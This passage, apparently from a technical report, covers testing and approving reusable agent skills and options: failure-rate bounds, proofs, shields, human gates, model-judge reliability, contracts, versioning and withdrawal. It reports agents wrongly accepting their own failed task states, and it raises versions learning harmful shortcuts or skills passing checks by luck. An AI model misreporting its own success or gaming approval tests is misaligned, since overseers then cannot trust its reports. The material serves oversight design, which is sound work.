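The following sheet describes an option in the four-room grid of Sutton and colleagues. The room has five by five cells, from (1,1) at the bottom left to (5,5) at the top right. The target doorway is at (6,3), in the right-hand wall, and the other doorway is at (2,6), above the second column. In the top two rows, the policy moves down to the middle row. In the middle row, it moves right. In the bottom two rows, it moves right to the last column, then up to the middle row. The figures in the sheet are calculated from the grid's movement probabilities, which are 2/3 for the intended direction and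 1/9 for each of the others. For a robot, a tester would have to estimate the figures from test runs and state how many runs were used.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | "Go to the right-hand doorway", version 1. Covers the policy, the start set and the stopping rule |
| Where it may start | Any of the room's 25 cells, or the other doorway |
| When it stops | As soon as the agent is outside the room. Both doorways count as outside |
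| Where it ends, from inside the room | The target doorway in 99 percent of runs, averaged over the 25 cells, and in 87 percent from the worst cell, (2,5). Otherwise the other doorway |
| Where it ends, from the other doorway | The target doorway in 58 percent of runs, the doorway where it started in 31 percent, the neighbouring room in 11 percent |
| What it changes on the way | The agent's position only. It may pass through any cell of the room |
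| Length of a run | Between 3 and 14 steps on average, depending on the start. No maximum |
| Outside the start set | The policy is undefined, and the agent must not start the option there |
| Not tested | Obstacles in the room, a closed doorway, a different chance of slipping |

With an effect such as "the agent is in the right-hand doorway", a reviewer would not have seen the 58 percent. When the option starts in the other doorway, a sideways slip sends the agent into the wall, and it stays where it was. Since that doorway counts as outside the room, the option then stops after one step. A reviewer could ask for a different stopping rule, so that the option continues when a slip leaves the agent in its starting doorway. This would be better than removing the doorway from the start set, because no other option among the eight doorway options leads from there into this room, and an agent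 limited to approved macros could then no longer enter the room that way.

The option has no maximum length because its stopping rule depends only on the current state, and a run of bad luck can always continue. A time limit would need a stopping rule that also counts steps. For a neural network, which produces an action for any input, the entry for states outside the start set should instead specify what prevents the agent from starting the option there.

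The sheet lists the option's version because, as Verma and colleagues point out, an agent's capabilities can change after an update to its algorithms even when its primitive actions stay the same. The new stopping rule would make this option version 2, and all the figures for the other doorway would need recalculating.

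## Testing a candidate before approval

A tester fills in a review sheet for a robot or a web agent by running the frozen candidate many times and counting the failures.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a candidate fails in a share $p$ of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The tester wants the largest $p$ that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

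$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in $n$ runs can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. That limit is 1 percent after 300 runs and 0.1 percent after 3,000. A single failure raises it to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6 percent for 300 runs. If an engineer then repairs the fault, the count starts again from zero.

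Whether a 1 percent failure limit is good enough depends on how often the agent uses the macro. At 1,000 uses a day, it allows ten failures a day. Lower limits are expensive to test because they require more episodes. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that control a simulated two-armed robot. With the best model, the average test episode cost $1.33 in model fees, so 300 episodes would cost about $400 and 3,000 about $4,000.

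The runs also have to be independent. A deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator does the same thing every time it starts from the same state, so 300 repetitions from that state count as one test. A clean run shows only that the failures the tester checks for did not occur. If the tester checks only whether the robot holds the cup at the end, even 3,000 clean runs don't show whether it hit the glass next to the cup.

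### When the starting states change

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the mix of starting states used in the test. The doorway option reaches its target in 99 percent of runs from inside the room but in only 58 percent from the room's other doorway. A tester who draws uniformly from all 26 starting states will measure a success rate of about 97 percent. An agent that uses the option mainly to cross the room will usually start it from the other doorway, where it fails 42 percent of the time.

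If the tester knows that no starting state is more than $c$ times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most $c$ times the rate in testing. The other doorway made up 1/26 of the tests. If every use starts there, $c$ is 26, and a tested limit of 1 percent allows a failure rate of up to 26 percent. The tests give no limit for starting states they left out. The mix of starting states in use also keeps changing, because the policy over options decides when to run each macro and continues to learn. It is safer to group the starting states by kind and do 300 runs for each group.

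In robotics, a policy's success rate can fall sharply when scenes differ from its training data, and its score in familiar scenes may not predict how far. Fang and colleagues compare published results for policies trained on 50 simulated tasks. One of them, FastWAM, succeeded in 77.8 percent of episodes in clean scenes like those in its training data, but in only 1.9 percent when textures, lighting and table heights were randomized and extra objects were added. The trained policy that held up best fell from 70.7 to 46.0 percent. Fang and colleagues' own system, which stores what it learns as text, scored 83.6 percent in clean scenes and 83.2 percent in random ones.

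### Picking the best of many candidates

Discovery algorithms produce many candidates, and some will pass a test by luck. Machado and colleagues obtained 1,024 options for each Atari game. If every option for a game had a 1 percent chance of failing on any run, the chance of an option completing 300 runs without a failure would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9 percent. About 50 options would therefore pass a 300-run test without being any better than the rest.

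With $K$ candidates, the tester can be 95 percent confident that all those with a clean record have a failure rate below

$$\frac{\ln(20K)}{n}.$$

For 1,024 candidates and 300 runs each, the limit is 3.3 percent instead of 1. Lowering it to 1 percent requires about 990 runs per candidate, or about a million in total. Screening the candidates with a few runs each, discarding those results, and retesting the survivors takes far fewer runs. If ten survive, $K$ is 10 and each needs only about 530 new runs.

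The same problem arises when an engineer or an agent keeps revising one candidate until it passes. The test scenes have then become training material, so passing them all is weak evidence that the candidate will work in new scenes.

### Proofs for a single option

Unlike a trial run, which follows one path, a proof can cover every starting state at once. But the proof is only as reliable as the model of the environment it uses.

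**Reachability analysis** calculates every state the system could be in after each step. Consider a robot that drives towards a wall and should stop about a metre away. A network with one neuron sets how far it drives in each step, $u = \max(0,\ 0.5x - 0.5)$, where $x$ is the distance to the wall in metres. The wheels may slip by up to 0.1 metres in either direction. If the robot starts between 4 and 5 metres away, its possible distances are:

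| After step | Nearest (m) | Farthest (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.32 |

If the option stops after five steps, the robot cannot get closer than 0.9 metres to the wall. Without a step limit, it could touch the wall by step 14. Within a metre of the wall, the network no longer drives forward, but slips can still move the robot 0.1 metres closer at each step. Trial runs would almost never show the robot touching the wall, because that takes a long series of the largest possible slips, all towards the wall.

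With larger networks, the exact set of reachable states gets too complicated, so software encloses it in a simpler, slightly larger shape. The excess grows with each step, so the software may fail to prove that a safe policy is safe. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) verified a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons that drives an underpowered car up a hill. The car had two state variables, position and speed. Newer tools can handle much larger networks if the question concerns a single decision. For example, alpha-beta-CROWN can prove that small changes to an image's pixels cannot change the label given by a classifier with millions of parameters. An option, however, makes many decisions in a row, and each affects the next input.

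**A policy written as a program** is easier to check because an engineer can go through its rules one at a time. If every move succeeds, each move the doorway policy chooses inside the room brings the agent one cell closer to the target doorway. No cell in the room is more than seven moves away, so the option ends in that doorway within seven steps from any of the 25 cells. If moves can slip, this proof no longer holds, and the engineer has to calculate probabilities.

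Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network's learned policy in a simplified game of Pong. They proved that the tree, which had about 30 nodes, never loses. The proof does not cover the network.

### Blocking forbidden actions at run time

A shield checks each primitive action before the environment receives it and blocks any that could lead to a forbidden state. The safety guarantee comes from the shield and its model of the environment, so the policy can be arbitrarily large and opaque.

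*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) uses a 100-litre water tank as an example. The agent opens and closes a valve and must never let the tank overflow or run dry. An open valve adds up to two litres a second, and the agent must keep each new setting for three seconds. The shield must therefore refuse to open the valve when there is too little room for six more litres. To look ahead like this, it needs a model small enough for software to check every case.

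A shield can block actions that the policy chooses, but it cannot prevent accidental moves. In the cell just below the other doorway, the doorway option chooses to move down, but one time in nine the agent accidentally moves up into the doorway instead. Forbidding "up" in that cell would change nothing, because the policy never chooses it there.

A shield also changes how the macro behaves. If the policy keeps choosing a blocked action and the macro has no time limit, the agent may stand still forever. The tester should therefore run the candidate with the shield in place, and the approval should cover the macro and shield together.

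### A gate where a person decides

*MOTIO* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) describes a working approval gate for humanoid robots. A language-model agent receives a goal in words, a video of a person doing the task, and 3D models of the objects. It writes a program for the robot, runs it in a physics simulator, examines the measurements and a series of still images, and revises the program. A person can ask for changes before approving a version for reuse.

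The simulator and a person sensibly split the testing. For each task, a check on the simulated state determines whether the physical event happened. In the stapling task, the robot's right palm must press the stapler while its left hand steadies the paper, and the contact must last 30 milliseconds. The person judges whether the robot does what was intended and moves well, because the event check alone would accept an awkward withdrawal of the hand as long as the staple went in. The reviewer of the stapling skill asked that the robot press with its palm and withdraw its hand more naturally, and the agent rewrote those phases.

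Ma and colleagues recorded what happened before the first approval of each of 33 skills. The median skill went through 18 simulated versions, ten visual inspections by the agent and one revision request from a person, and took 2.8 hours from request to approval, including breaks. The sample contains only approved skills, so the rejection rate can't be calculated from it, and nobody planted faults to test whether the reviewers would find them.

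The most thoroughly tested skill, which picks up a bottle, carries it across an office and drops it in a bin, succeeded in all 31 simulated layouts. Ma and colleagues chose 11 of the layouts by hand, used 12 more during development and generated only eight after freezing the controller. Eight successes in eight runs put the upper limit on the failure rate at 31 percent, whereas the rule of three would put it at about 9 percent if all 31 layouts counted. The researchers also excluded layouts where the robot had no workable place to stand or path to follow. The system planned a new route for every layout, so an approval of this skill has to include the planner.

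The skill ran once on the real robot, without a retry. After one clean run, the true failure rate could still be as high as 95 percent. As another safeguard, the system tried out its plan in simulation before the robot moved. Planning and checking a 124-second task took 171 seconds. This kind of check delays every use, but it tests the plan against the actual room, which no earlier test can do.

### A gate that ignores the agent's own report

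Fang and colleagues' system builds its skills before it learns any particular task. It cuts demonstrations into segments such as grasping, carrying and placing, and looks for segments that its existing skills can't reproduce. A coding agent writes new skills for these gaps in a sandbox. A separate program, the driver, then decides which to accept, and it disregards whatever the coding agent reports about its own work:

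1. The driver scans the code and rejects forbidden imports, names of tasks or objects, and fixed positions.
2. It runs the skill to see whether it reproduces the segments that the agent wrote it for.
3. It tries the skill on up to three other demonstrations in which the object is at least 5 centimetres away. If the skill works on none of them, the driver rejects it as a mere replay.
4. It reruns all the demonstrations with the accepted skills and the candidates together, and drops a candidate when its confirmed losses outweigh its gains.
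5. When further rounds no longer improve coverage, it freezes the set.

The system's later results show why an agent's report is poor evidence. During deployment, the agent itself checks whether it has finished a task. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it failed 166 of 1,000 test episodes, and in 47 of those it had accepted a final state that the simulator's official check rejected. The weaker GPT-5.6-Luna failed 221 episodes but made this mistake in only 32.

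The gate as described has no human step, and it tests whether a skill is useful, not whether it is harmful. Its rule on losses and gains would admit a skill that makes one task fail and two others succeed. That may be reasonable for a benchmark score, but someone approving macros would want certain losses to disqualify a skill. The transfer test is also lenient, since one success in three is enough. Fang and colleagues' ablations remove other parts of the system but not this gate, so its contribution to the final score is unknown.

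A sensible design would run the driver's checks before asking for the human approval that *MOTIO* requires, so the reviewer would see only candidates that work in more than one place.

### Four kinds of automatic verifier

Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveys 124 papers on language-model agents whose skill libraries change over time. Nearly all the skills are code, written instructions or packages of both, and the survey leaves out classical option discovery. Four of its main kinds of verifier are relevant to an approval gate:

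| Verifier | When it runs | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | Before admission | High | Narrow | A skill passes its test and fails elsewhere |
| Language-model judge | Before admission and in later sweeps | Medium | Medium | The judge's standards drift, or a skill exploits the scoring rules |
| Rollback check | After a trial admission | Medium | Behaviour on the probe tasks | A fault outside the probe tasks goes unnoticed |
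| Later usefulness | During use | Low | Grows with use | A harmful skill operates until enough evidence builds up |

A system called PSN admits a change provisionally and rolls it back if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20 percent. This check catches severe damage, but a fault that appears in 5 percent of runs has only a 14 percent chance of appearing at least once in three runs.

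Checking whether a skill is useful is still worthwhile. Li reports a benchmark of 49 public software engineering skills, in which 39 brought no improvement and three made the agent worse. A reviewer should not rely on this check for safety, because the agent has to use the skill before any evidence exists.

There is good evidence that some verification is better than none. In CoEvoSkills, removing the model that checked new skills lowered the pass rate from 71.1 to 41.1 percent. In SkillWeaver, an agent for websites did worse on the hardest tasks with a library built without practice and verification than with no library. Both results measure task success, not the prevention of harm.

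Experts can disagree about what kind of check a system has. Li lists EvoSkill among the systems with executed tests, while *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists a language-model judge for it. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the check itself. Badhe and colleagues also point out that skills of this kind, unlike fixed workflows and typed tools, can be only partly verified before use.

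### How often model judges agree with people

A language-model judge reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Several works have compared such judges with people. *iPrefBench* (2026) and *iOSWorld* (2026) made this comparison for agents that operate phones, and *EVIDENT* (2026) made it for agents that use graphical interfaces. *ClawTrack* (2026) scored single turns, and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) scored subgoals.

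Most of them report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If half of all runs succeed, two people guessing at random will agree half the time, so an agreement of 89 percent gives a kappa of $(0.89 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.78$.

| Source | Sample | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | 100 runs | 97% | 0.94 |
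| *EVIDENT* | 126 runs, three judges | 88–92% | 0.82–0.87 |
| *iOSWorld* | 128 runs | 89% | 0.77 |
| *ClawTrack* | 50 turns, four scores each | – | 0.85 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | Subgoals | – | 0.84–0.92 |

The last row overstates agreement, because the researchers counted every case that people found ambiguous as agreement. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs as successes or failures, with two to four students labelling each run. Two students labelling the same run agreed 88.4 percent of the time, so a judge that matches one person 89 percent of the time may be about as reliable as a second person. Bigger judge models did not help in *iOSWorld*, where one large judge rejected too many good runs.

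Judges assess outcomes more reliably than the steps leading to them. In *EVIDENT*, judges and people rarely disagreed about whether the agent had completed the task, but they disagreed more often about whether it had seen the evidence for its answer, especially when that evidence was in an image. One reason, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), is that judges can assess an end state by itself but must assess each step of a long run in light of what came before, sometimes over hundreds of steps. This makes judges less useful for approving options, because how an option reaches its result matters as much as the result.

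High agreement on a balanced sample can also mislead when failures are rare. Suppose a macro fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the judge catches nine of these but also flags 10 percent of the good runs. It will flag 108 runs, 99 of which are good. The judge is still useful, since a person can watch 108 recordings instead of 1,000 and find nine of the ten failures.

If the judge misses a share $m$ of failures and flags nothing in $n$ runs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from $3/n$ to $3/(n(1-m))$. With $m = 0.1$ and 300 runs, the limit is 1.1 percent instead of 1 percent, a negligible difference. But if the judge never detects a certain kind of failure, such as a scratch too small to show in the image, $m$ is 1 for that kind, and no number of runs can set a limit on its rate.

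All these judges assessed runs or parts of runs. *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic audit of the skills themselves, which is closer to approving an option. The audit covers skills for medical research, such as finding literature or planning a study. It rejects any skill with faults such as invented citations or unsafe code. It scores the rest from 0 to 100, with 40 percent of the weight on the skill's files and 60 percent on its output for three to seven test inputs. A skill with 90 for its files and 70 for its output scores 78, which is enough for a limited release but not for full production.

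Two experts reviewed the same 75 skills and disagreed about whether to release 48 of them. The agreement coefficient between their scores was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between the tool's scores and the experts' average, it was 0.45. Hou and colleagues present this as better than the human baseline, but an average of two scores is less erratic than a single score and so easier to match. The 95 percent confidence interval for the tool's coefficient, 0.25 to 0.61, also includes the experts' 0.30. For writing skills, the tool's coefficient was −0.57, so it tended to rank them in the opposite order from the experts.

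The experts found serious faults. For example, one skill that forecast trends in research funding presented made-up data as if it had come from a real database. But if two experts with the same scoring guide disagree this often, approval by a single reviewer will depend heavily on who that reviewer is. Model judges are useful for choosing which recordings a person should watch, but the evidence does not support letting them approve skills by themselves.

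### An order for the tests

The order below suits a robot skill with a simulator. It starts with the tests that take the least effort, which rule out most bad candidates before anyone has to watch them.

| Test | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the code and the review sheet | Seconds | A fixed position, a forbidden import, a missing time limit |
| Replay the skill where the agent learned it | A few runs | The expected physical event does not occur |
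| Move the objects and repeat | A few more runs | The skill works only in the original position |
| Rerun tasks that the approved set already handles | Dozens of runs or more | A task that used to succeed now fails |
| Run the frozen version in new scenes, for each group of starting states | Hundreds of runs per group | Any failure, or a worse rate than during development |
| Have a model judge read the records | One or more model calls per run | A low score, or a conflict with the event check |
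| Attempt a proof, if the policy is small | An engineer's time to model the environment | A counterexample, or reachable states that overlap with forbidden ones |
| Have a person watch the flagged runs and a random sample | Minutes per recording | Behaviour that no check was looking for |
| Run the skill on the real machine, with a shield and a supervisor | Staff, hardware and some risk | The shield intervenes, or the robot departs from the simulated run |

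A proof may be inconclusive only because the software overestimated the set of states the candidate can reach, so this result is not a sign of danger. The candidate can still go on to human review, with a note that the proof was inconclusive.

After a repair, the new version goes back to the first row. The tester can reuse most of the material, but not the new scenes. Once an engineer has seen which of them caused a failure, they count as development material, so the next version needs scenes that nobody has used.

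## Approving combinations and keeping approvals valid

A macro's test record covers the states the macro was tested from. In use, the macro starts in whatever state the previous one ended in, and the policy over options chooses the previous one. With 20 approved macros, this policy can produce $20^5 = 3{,}200{,}000$ different sequences of length five. A reviewer who spent a minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need almost 27 years. A 21st macro would add another 884,101 sequences.

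Many of these sequences cannot occur, because each macro may start only in certain states. If only four macros can start wherever a given macro ends, 5,120 sequences remain. Those would still take 85 hours to review, and the agent goes on to run more macros after the fifth.

### Two harmless macros and a wet floor

Suppose a kitchen robot has two approved macros. "Plug the sink" puts the plug in the drain, and "flush the tap" runs the water for five minutes to clear the pipe. The tap delivers 6 litres a minute and the sink holds 15. If the robot flushes the tap first, all 30 litres go down the drain, but if it plugs the sink first, the sink fills in two and a half minutes and the other 15 litres overflow onto the floor.

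The drain was always open when the testers tried "flush the tap", so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. The review sheet for "flush the tap" gave the start states as "robot at the sink, tap off", which is also true after the robot has plugged the sink. Adding "drain open" to that entry fixes the problem by ruling out every sequence, of any length, in which the robot would flush the tap into a plugged sink.

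Twenty macros form only 400 ordered pairs, but checking neighbouring pairs works only if each macro's description accounts for conditions that the macro leaves unchanged. Suppose the robot plugs the sink, wipes the counter and then flushes the tap. Plugging and wiping are harmless together, and so are wiping and flushing, but the full sequence could make the sink overflow. The check can catch this only if the end states of "wipe the counter" include the possibility that the drain is still plugged.

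### Ending where the next macro can start

The general rule is that every state in which a macro can end must be an approved start state of the macro that follows. Skill chaining applies this idea during training by working backwards from a goal. An overview titled *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. The agent learns an option that reaches the goal of the whole task.
2. It identifies the states from which this option succeeds within a time limit. These become the option's initiation set.
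3. It learns another option whose objective is to reach that initiation set, and finds the new option's own initiation set in the same way.
4. It repeats the process, so that each new option leads to a state where an earlier one can start.

The method needs a task with an explicit goal state, and the agent must first find that goal by exploring without options. The initiation sets are also learned estimates, so a reviewer still has to test whether each option ends in a state where the next one can start.

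*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a macro's stopping does not show that it worked. If "remove the plug" times out, the drain is still closed. When a reviewer compares a macro's end states with the next macro's start states, the end states must include such outcomes, or the agent must check the result before it continues.

A chain of skills may fail even when each skill's end states match the next skill's starting states. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) reports that end states can drift away from those the next skill handles well, so that later subtasks fail. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) addresses this by saving the full simulator state at the end of each successful run and training the next skill from those states. It also compares each skill's success rate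 within the chain with its success rate alone. A reviewer should ask for both figures, because a large difference shows that the tests of the skill alone used the wrong starting states.

### Contracts that hold in any order

A contract specifies what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed contracts for autonomous systems that contain neural networks. For a macro, the assumption describes the start states, and the guarantee describes the end states and whatever must remain true throughout. The contract for "flush the tap" could assume that the drain is open and the tap is off at the start, and guarantee that the floor stays dry throughout and the tap is off again within six minutes.

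In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) proved contracts of this kind for a simulated F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The track consists of five kinds of segment (straights, two left turns and two right turns) in an order unknown in advance. The researchers proved that within each segment the car gets from an entry region to an exit region without touching a wall, and that every exit region lies inside the entry region of every possible next segment. With five kinds of segment there are only 25 joins to check, and the result covers tracks of any length. A separate network recognizes the type of segment from laser readings and sometimes gets it wrong, but the proof allows for its mistakes.

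The guarantee requires very precise driving. The entry region computed for the car was 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long, with a fixed speed and almost no variation in heading. The researchers enlarged it slightly for the proof. Each of the four turns then required 1,000 verification runs, which took between 6 and 12 hours each on average. The total was about 36,500 hours of computing, or 19 days on their 80-core machine if each run used one core. Retraining the network for one turn would mean repeating that turn's 1,000 runs.

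### From the reliability of each macro to that of the task

For most macros, a tester has a success rate instead of a proof. If ten macros each succeed 99 percent of the time and their failures are independent, the whole sequence succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904,$$

or about 90 percent. For the sequence to reach 99 percent, each macro would have to succeed about 99.9 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that all ten do, a tester would need roughly 5,300 clean runs of each.

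Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose one of the ten macros is like the doorway option, whose success rate drops to 58 percent when it starts in the room's other doorway. If the macro before it always leaves the agent there, the whole sequence succeeds only 53 percent of the time. Dependence can also raise the success rate. If all ten macros fail only in poor light, and the light is poor 1 percent of the time, the sequence succeeds 99 percent of the time.

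Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, avoid the assumption by using the worst starting state. Each part of their system has entry conditions, exit conditions, a time limit and a minimum success probability $p$ that must hold from every entry state. Whenever a part's exit states overlap with another part's entry states, they must lie entirely inside them. The researchers proved that the system then completes its task at least as often as a calculation from these minimum probabilities predicts. For a fixed sequence of $k$ parts,

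$$P(\text{task succeeds}) \ge p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k.$$

The failures don't have to be independent, because each minimum holds wherever the previous part ended.

The test environment was a labyrinth where some rooms contained lava and every action had a 10 percent chance of going wrong. The agent had to meet a target of reaching the goal at least 95 percent of the time. The algorithm first chose the shortest route, which required one part to cross a lava room with 97 percent reliability. After 500,000 training steps, that part had reached only 88 percent, too low for any route that used it to meet the target. The algorithm then switched to a longer route around the lava, with five parts that each had to reach 99 percent, for an overall success rate of $0.99^5 = 0.951$. The measured success rate of the whole system closely matched the predictions.

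The researchers' estimates of each $p$ are the weak point. They used 300 runs from randomly drawn entry states, which measures the average success rate, but the theorem requires the worst-case rate. They acknowledge that the estimates are rough, especially when there are infinitely many entry states. The estimates are also subject to sampling error. Suppose a part fails in 3 of 300 runs, so its observed success rate is 99 percent. An earlier version of the work, *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), suggests Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, which at 95 percent confidence would support a rate of only 92 percent. An exact calculation supports 97.4 percent. Five parts at 97.4 percent would support about 88 percent for the whole task, well short of the target.

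### Harms outside the contract

A contract covers only the harms named in its guarantee. Ivanov and colleagues defined safety as not hitting the track walls. *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers* (2021) describes a verified controller, for the same type of car, that had not been trained for a bystander walking onto the track or a second car following behind, and would not react properly to either.

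The assumptions can also fail. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) includes a controller that finishes each track segment with the heading it needs for the next. It can drive any sequence of segments safely if it always receives the car's true position and heading. A dirty sensor would void that guarantee even if the controller hadn't changed.

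Some harm builds up over many runs that each satisfy the contract. If a robot gives a plant 200 millilitres of water per run, one run does no damage, but ten in one morning may kill the plant. The contract can prevent this only if it limits the total across runs, for example by allowing one run a day.

A contract about end states also doesn't describe the states in which a macro might be interrupted. If the policy over options interrupts "flush the tap" after a minute, the water is still running, and perhaps no approved macro is allowed to start in that state. In Neary and colleagues' scheme, the whole system stops when a part runs out of time. Stopping is acceptable in a labyrinth, but a robot holding a hot pan needs an approved way to put it down.

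Language-model agents can also carry text from one skill into the next. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 systems and 51 academic papers, gives an example from the coding agent Claude Code. A skill's advance permission to run certain commands lasts for one turn, but its instructions can stay in the model's context afterwards. A later skill may therefore start with leftover instructions that its testers never saw. For such agents, the start state has to include the text already in the context as well as files and permissions.

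### Macros built from macros

An option's policy can choose other options instead of primitive actions. *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (2023) defines skills this way and assumes that each can start in any state. This is convenient for learning, but it would let an agent run "flush the tap" while the drain is plugged.

Suppose an engineer combines "plug the sink", "fill the sink", "scrub the plates" and "remove the plug" into a macro called "wash the dishes". The reviewer can reuse the existing approvals for everything the contracts cover if the macro uses the approved versions, runs each to completion in the conditions it was approved for, and satisfies the start rule at every join. The reviewer still needs to check the joins, the total running time and anything that accumulates across the steps.

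Neary and colleagues tested such reuse by arranging the same six rooms into four labyrinths and training the system on them in turn. By the fourth labyrinth, the system already had every part it needed, and the algorithm verified that the combination would meet the 95 percent target without taking any steps there. This worked because the rooms had not changed and each policy's input was the agent's position relative to that policy's entry point.

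Other combinations need a fuller review:

| New macro | What to review |
|---|---|
| A fixed sequence of approved macros | The joins, the total time and anything that accumulates |
| A learned policy that chooses among approved macros | Every join it could choose, and whether it could loop forever |
| Approved macros with some primitive actions in between | The whole macro, as a new candidate |
| Two approved macros that run at the same time | The whole macro, because the tests ran each part alone |
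| Approved macros in a new place or with new equipment | The assumptions of every part, then the whole macro |

### Approving options that keep changing

Wayfarer, the Atari agent, learns online. Testing each of its ten options 300 times after every one of its roughly 12 million updates would take about 36 billion test runs. Since an approval covers only a frozen version, the question is how often to replace that version.

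Freezing each option permanently takes the least effort, but the agent then loses any later improvement and may be stuck when conditions change. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a trained door-opening skill that fails when a door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. A more flexible policy that chose primitive actions might have coped. They don't estimate how much such failures reduce performance.

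Some learning can continue after the approved options are frozen. An engineer can let a copy of the options keep learning in a simulator while the agent uses the approved version. The policy over options can also keep learning if the contracts hold for every order of macros, as they do for the F1/10 car. If the approval depends on the calculated reliability of one plan, as in the labyrinth, a different plan needs a new calculation.

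With periodic snapshots, the reviewer examines a new frozen version at fixed intervals. Twenty snapshots of Wayfarer would require 200 option reviews. The agent would always be behind the learning copy, by up to one interval plus the review time. If Wayfarer's gun-fetching option in *Private Eye* emerged just after a snapshot at 5 percent of training, an agent limited to approved snapshots would have to wait until the 10 percent mark to get it. The policy over options may also need retraining after each snapshot, because the option with a given number may now behave differently.

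Re-testing after every change keeps the approved version most up to date, but it is practical only when changes are rare and affect one macro at a time. That is often true of skills written as code or text, but not of Wayfarer's options, which share a network. A compromise is to start a review only when the learning copy outperforms the approved version by a set margin in simulation. The agent gives up at most that margin, plus whatever it loses during the review. This seems the best arrangement for options that share a network, because the reviewer does no work when the new version brings little benefit. The comparison must also include safety tests, however, since a version may score higher because it has learned a harmful shortcut.

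### Versions and group admission at Zep

In *Learning by Doing* (2026), Chalef, Evans and colleagues at Zep AI describe a service their company sells for managing language-model agents' skills as they change. Each skill is a written procedure with steps and conditions for when to use it and when to stop. Language models write the skills from records of tasks that a tool, an authorized person or an outside system has confirmed were successful.

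A version never changes once the service has created it. Every edit produces a new version, and the old ones remain readable. Restoring an old version also creates a new one, so the history stays complete. The service sorts admitted versions into three tiers:

| Tier | Condition |
|---|---|
| Provisional | Evidence from one task attempt, including any retries |
| Corroborated | Evidence from two or more separate attempts |
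| Established | A good enough record in use |

For the top tier, the service uses the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the skill's success rate. Ten successes in ten uses give a value of 72 percent, and 100 in 100 give 96 percent. Agents can use provisional skills without waiting for approval, but these skills start with a lower search weight than skills with more support. A maintenance job can retire provisional skills that agents don't use, which removes them from search results.

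Zep's service shows a human reviewer related changes as a group and admits all of them or none. Suppose the kitchen robot's approved set contains "flush the tap" but not "plug the sink", and an engineer submits "plug the sink" together with a new version of "flush the tap" that requires an open drain. If the reviewer could approve only "plug the sink", the robot could flood the kitchen by plugging the sink and then running the old version of "flush the tap".

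By default, the service admits any candidate skill that passes its automatic checks, without human approval. It does not run the candidates. Chalef and colleagues chose this default so that the agent could use a new skill on its next task instead of waiting for a reviewer. Customers can require human approval for all skills or only for those that use certain tools, and they can also require test results from their own systems.

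In the three main benchmarks, skills from the service raised the pass rates of weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points, mostly on tasks that a stronger model had already solved. The experiments admitted skills automatically and did not test whether the tiers or group admission prevent harm. They did reveal a problem with merging. Two variants of a task had conflicting rules, one for items that were "liked and downloaded" and the other for items that were "liked or downloaded". The merged skill kept only one rule, and in two of the nine comparisons on that benchmark, agents did worse on this task with the skills than without them. A reviewer should therefore treat a merged skill as a new candidate, even if both originals are approved.

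Reviewers also need to know that the agent runs the version they approved. When Xia and colleagues checked two agent systems, they found a mismatch between a previewed change and the change applied. A digital fingerprint can prevent this. Before their experiments, Chalef and colleagues froze the skills in a file and recorded its SHA-256 digest, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. An approval record could include a digest like this, and the agent could refuse to load any version that doesn't match it.

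### Withdrawing a macro

Suppose a reviewer withdraws "remove the plug" because it scratches the sink. "Wash the dishes" uses that macro, so it must be withdrawn too, along with any larger macro that uses "wash the dishes". Zep's service applies a similar rule to evidence. When someone deletes the record of a past task, every skill that cites it immediately becomes unavailable, and the service then schedules a repair. It is likewise safer to suspend every macro that depends on a withdrawn one before deciding which can return.

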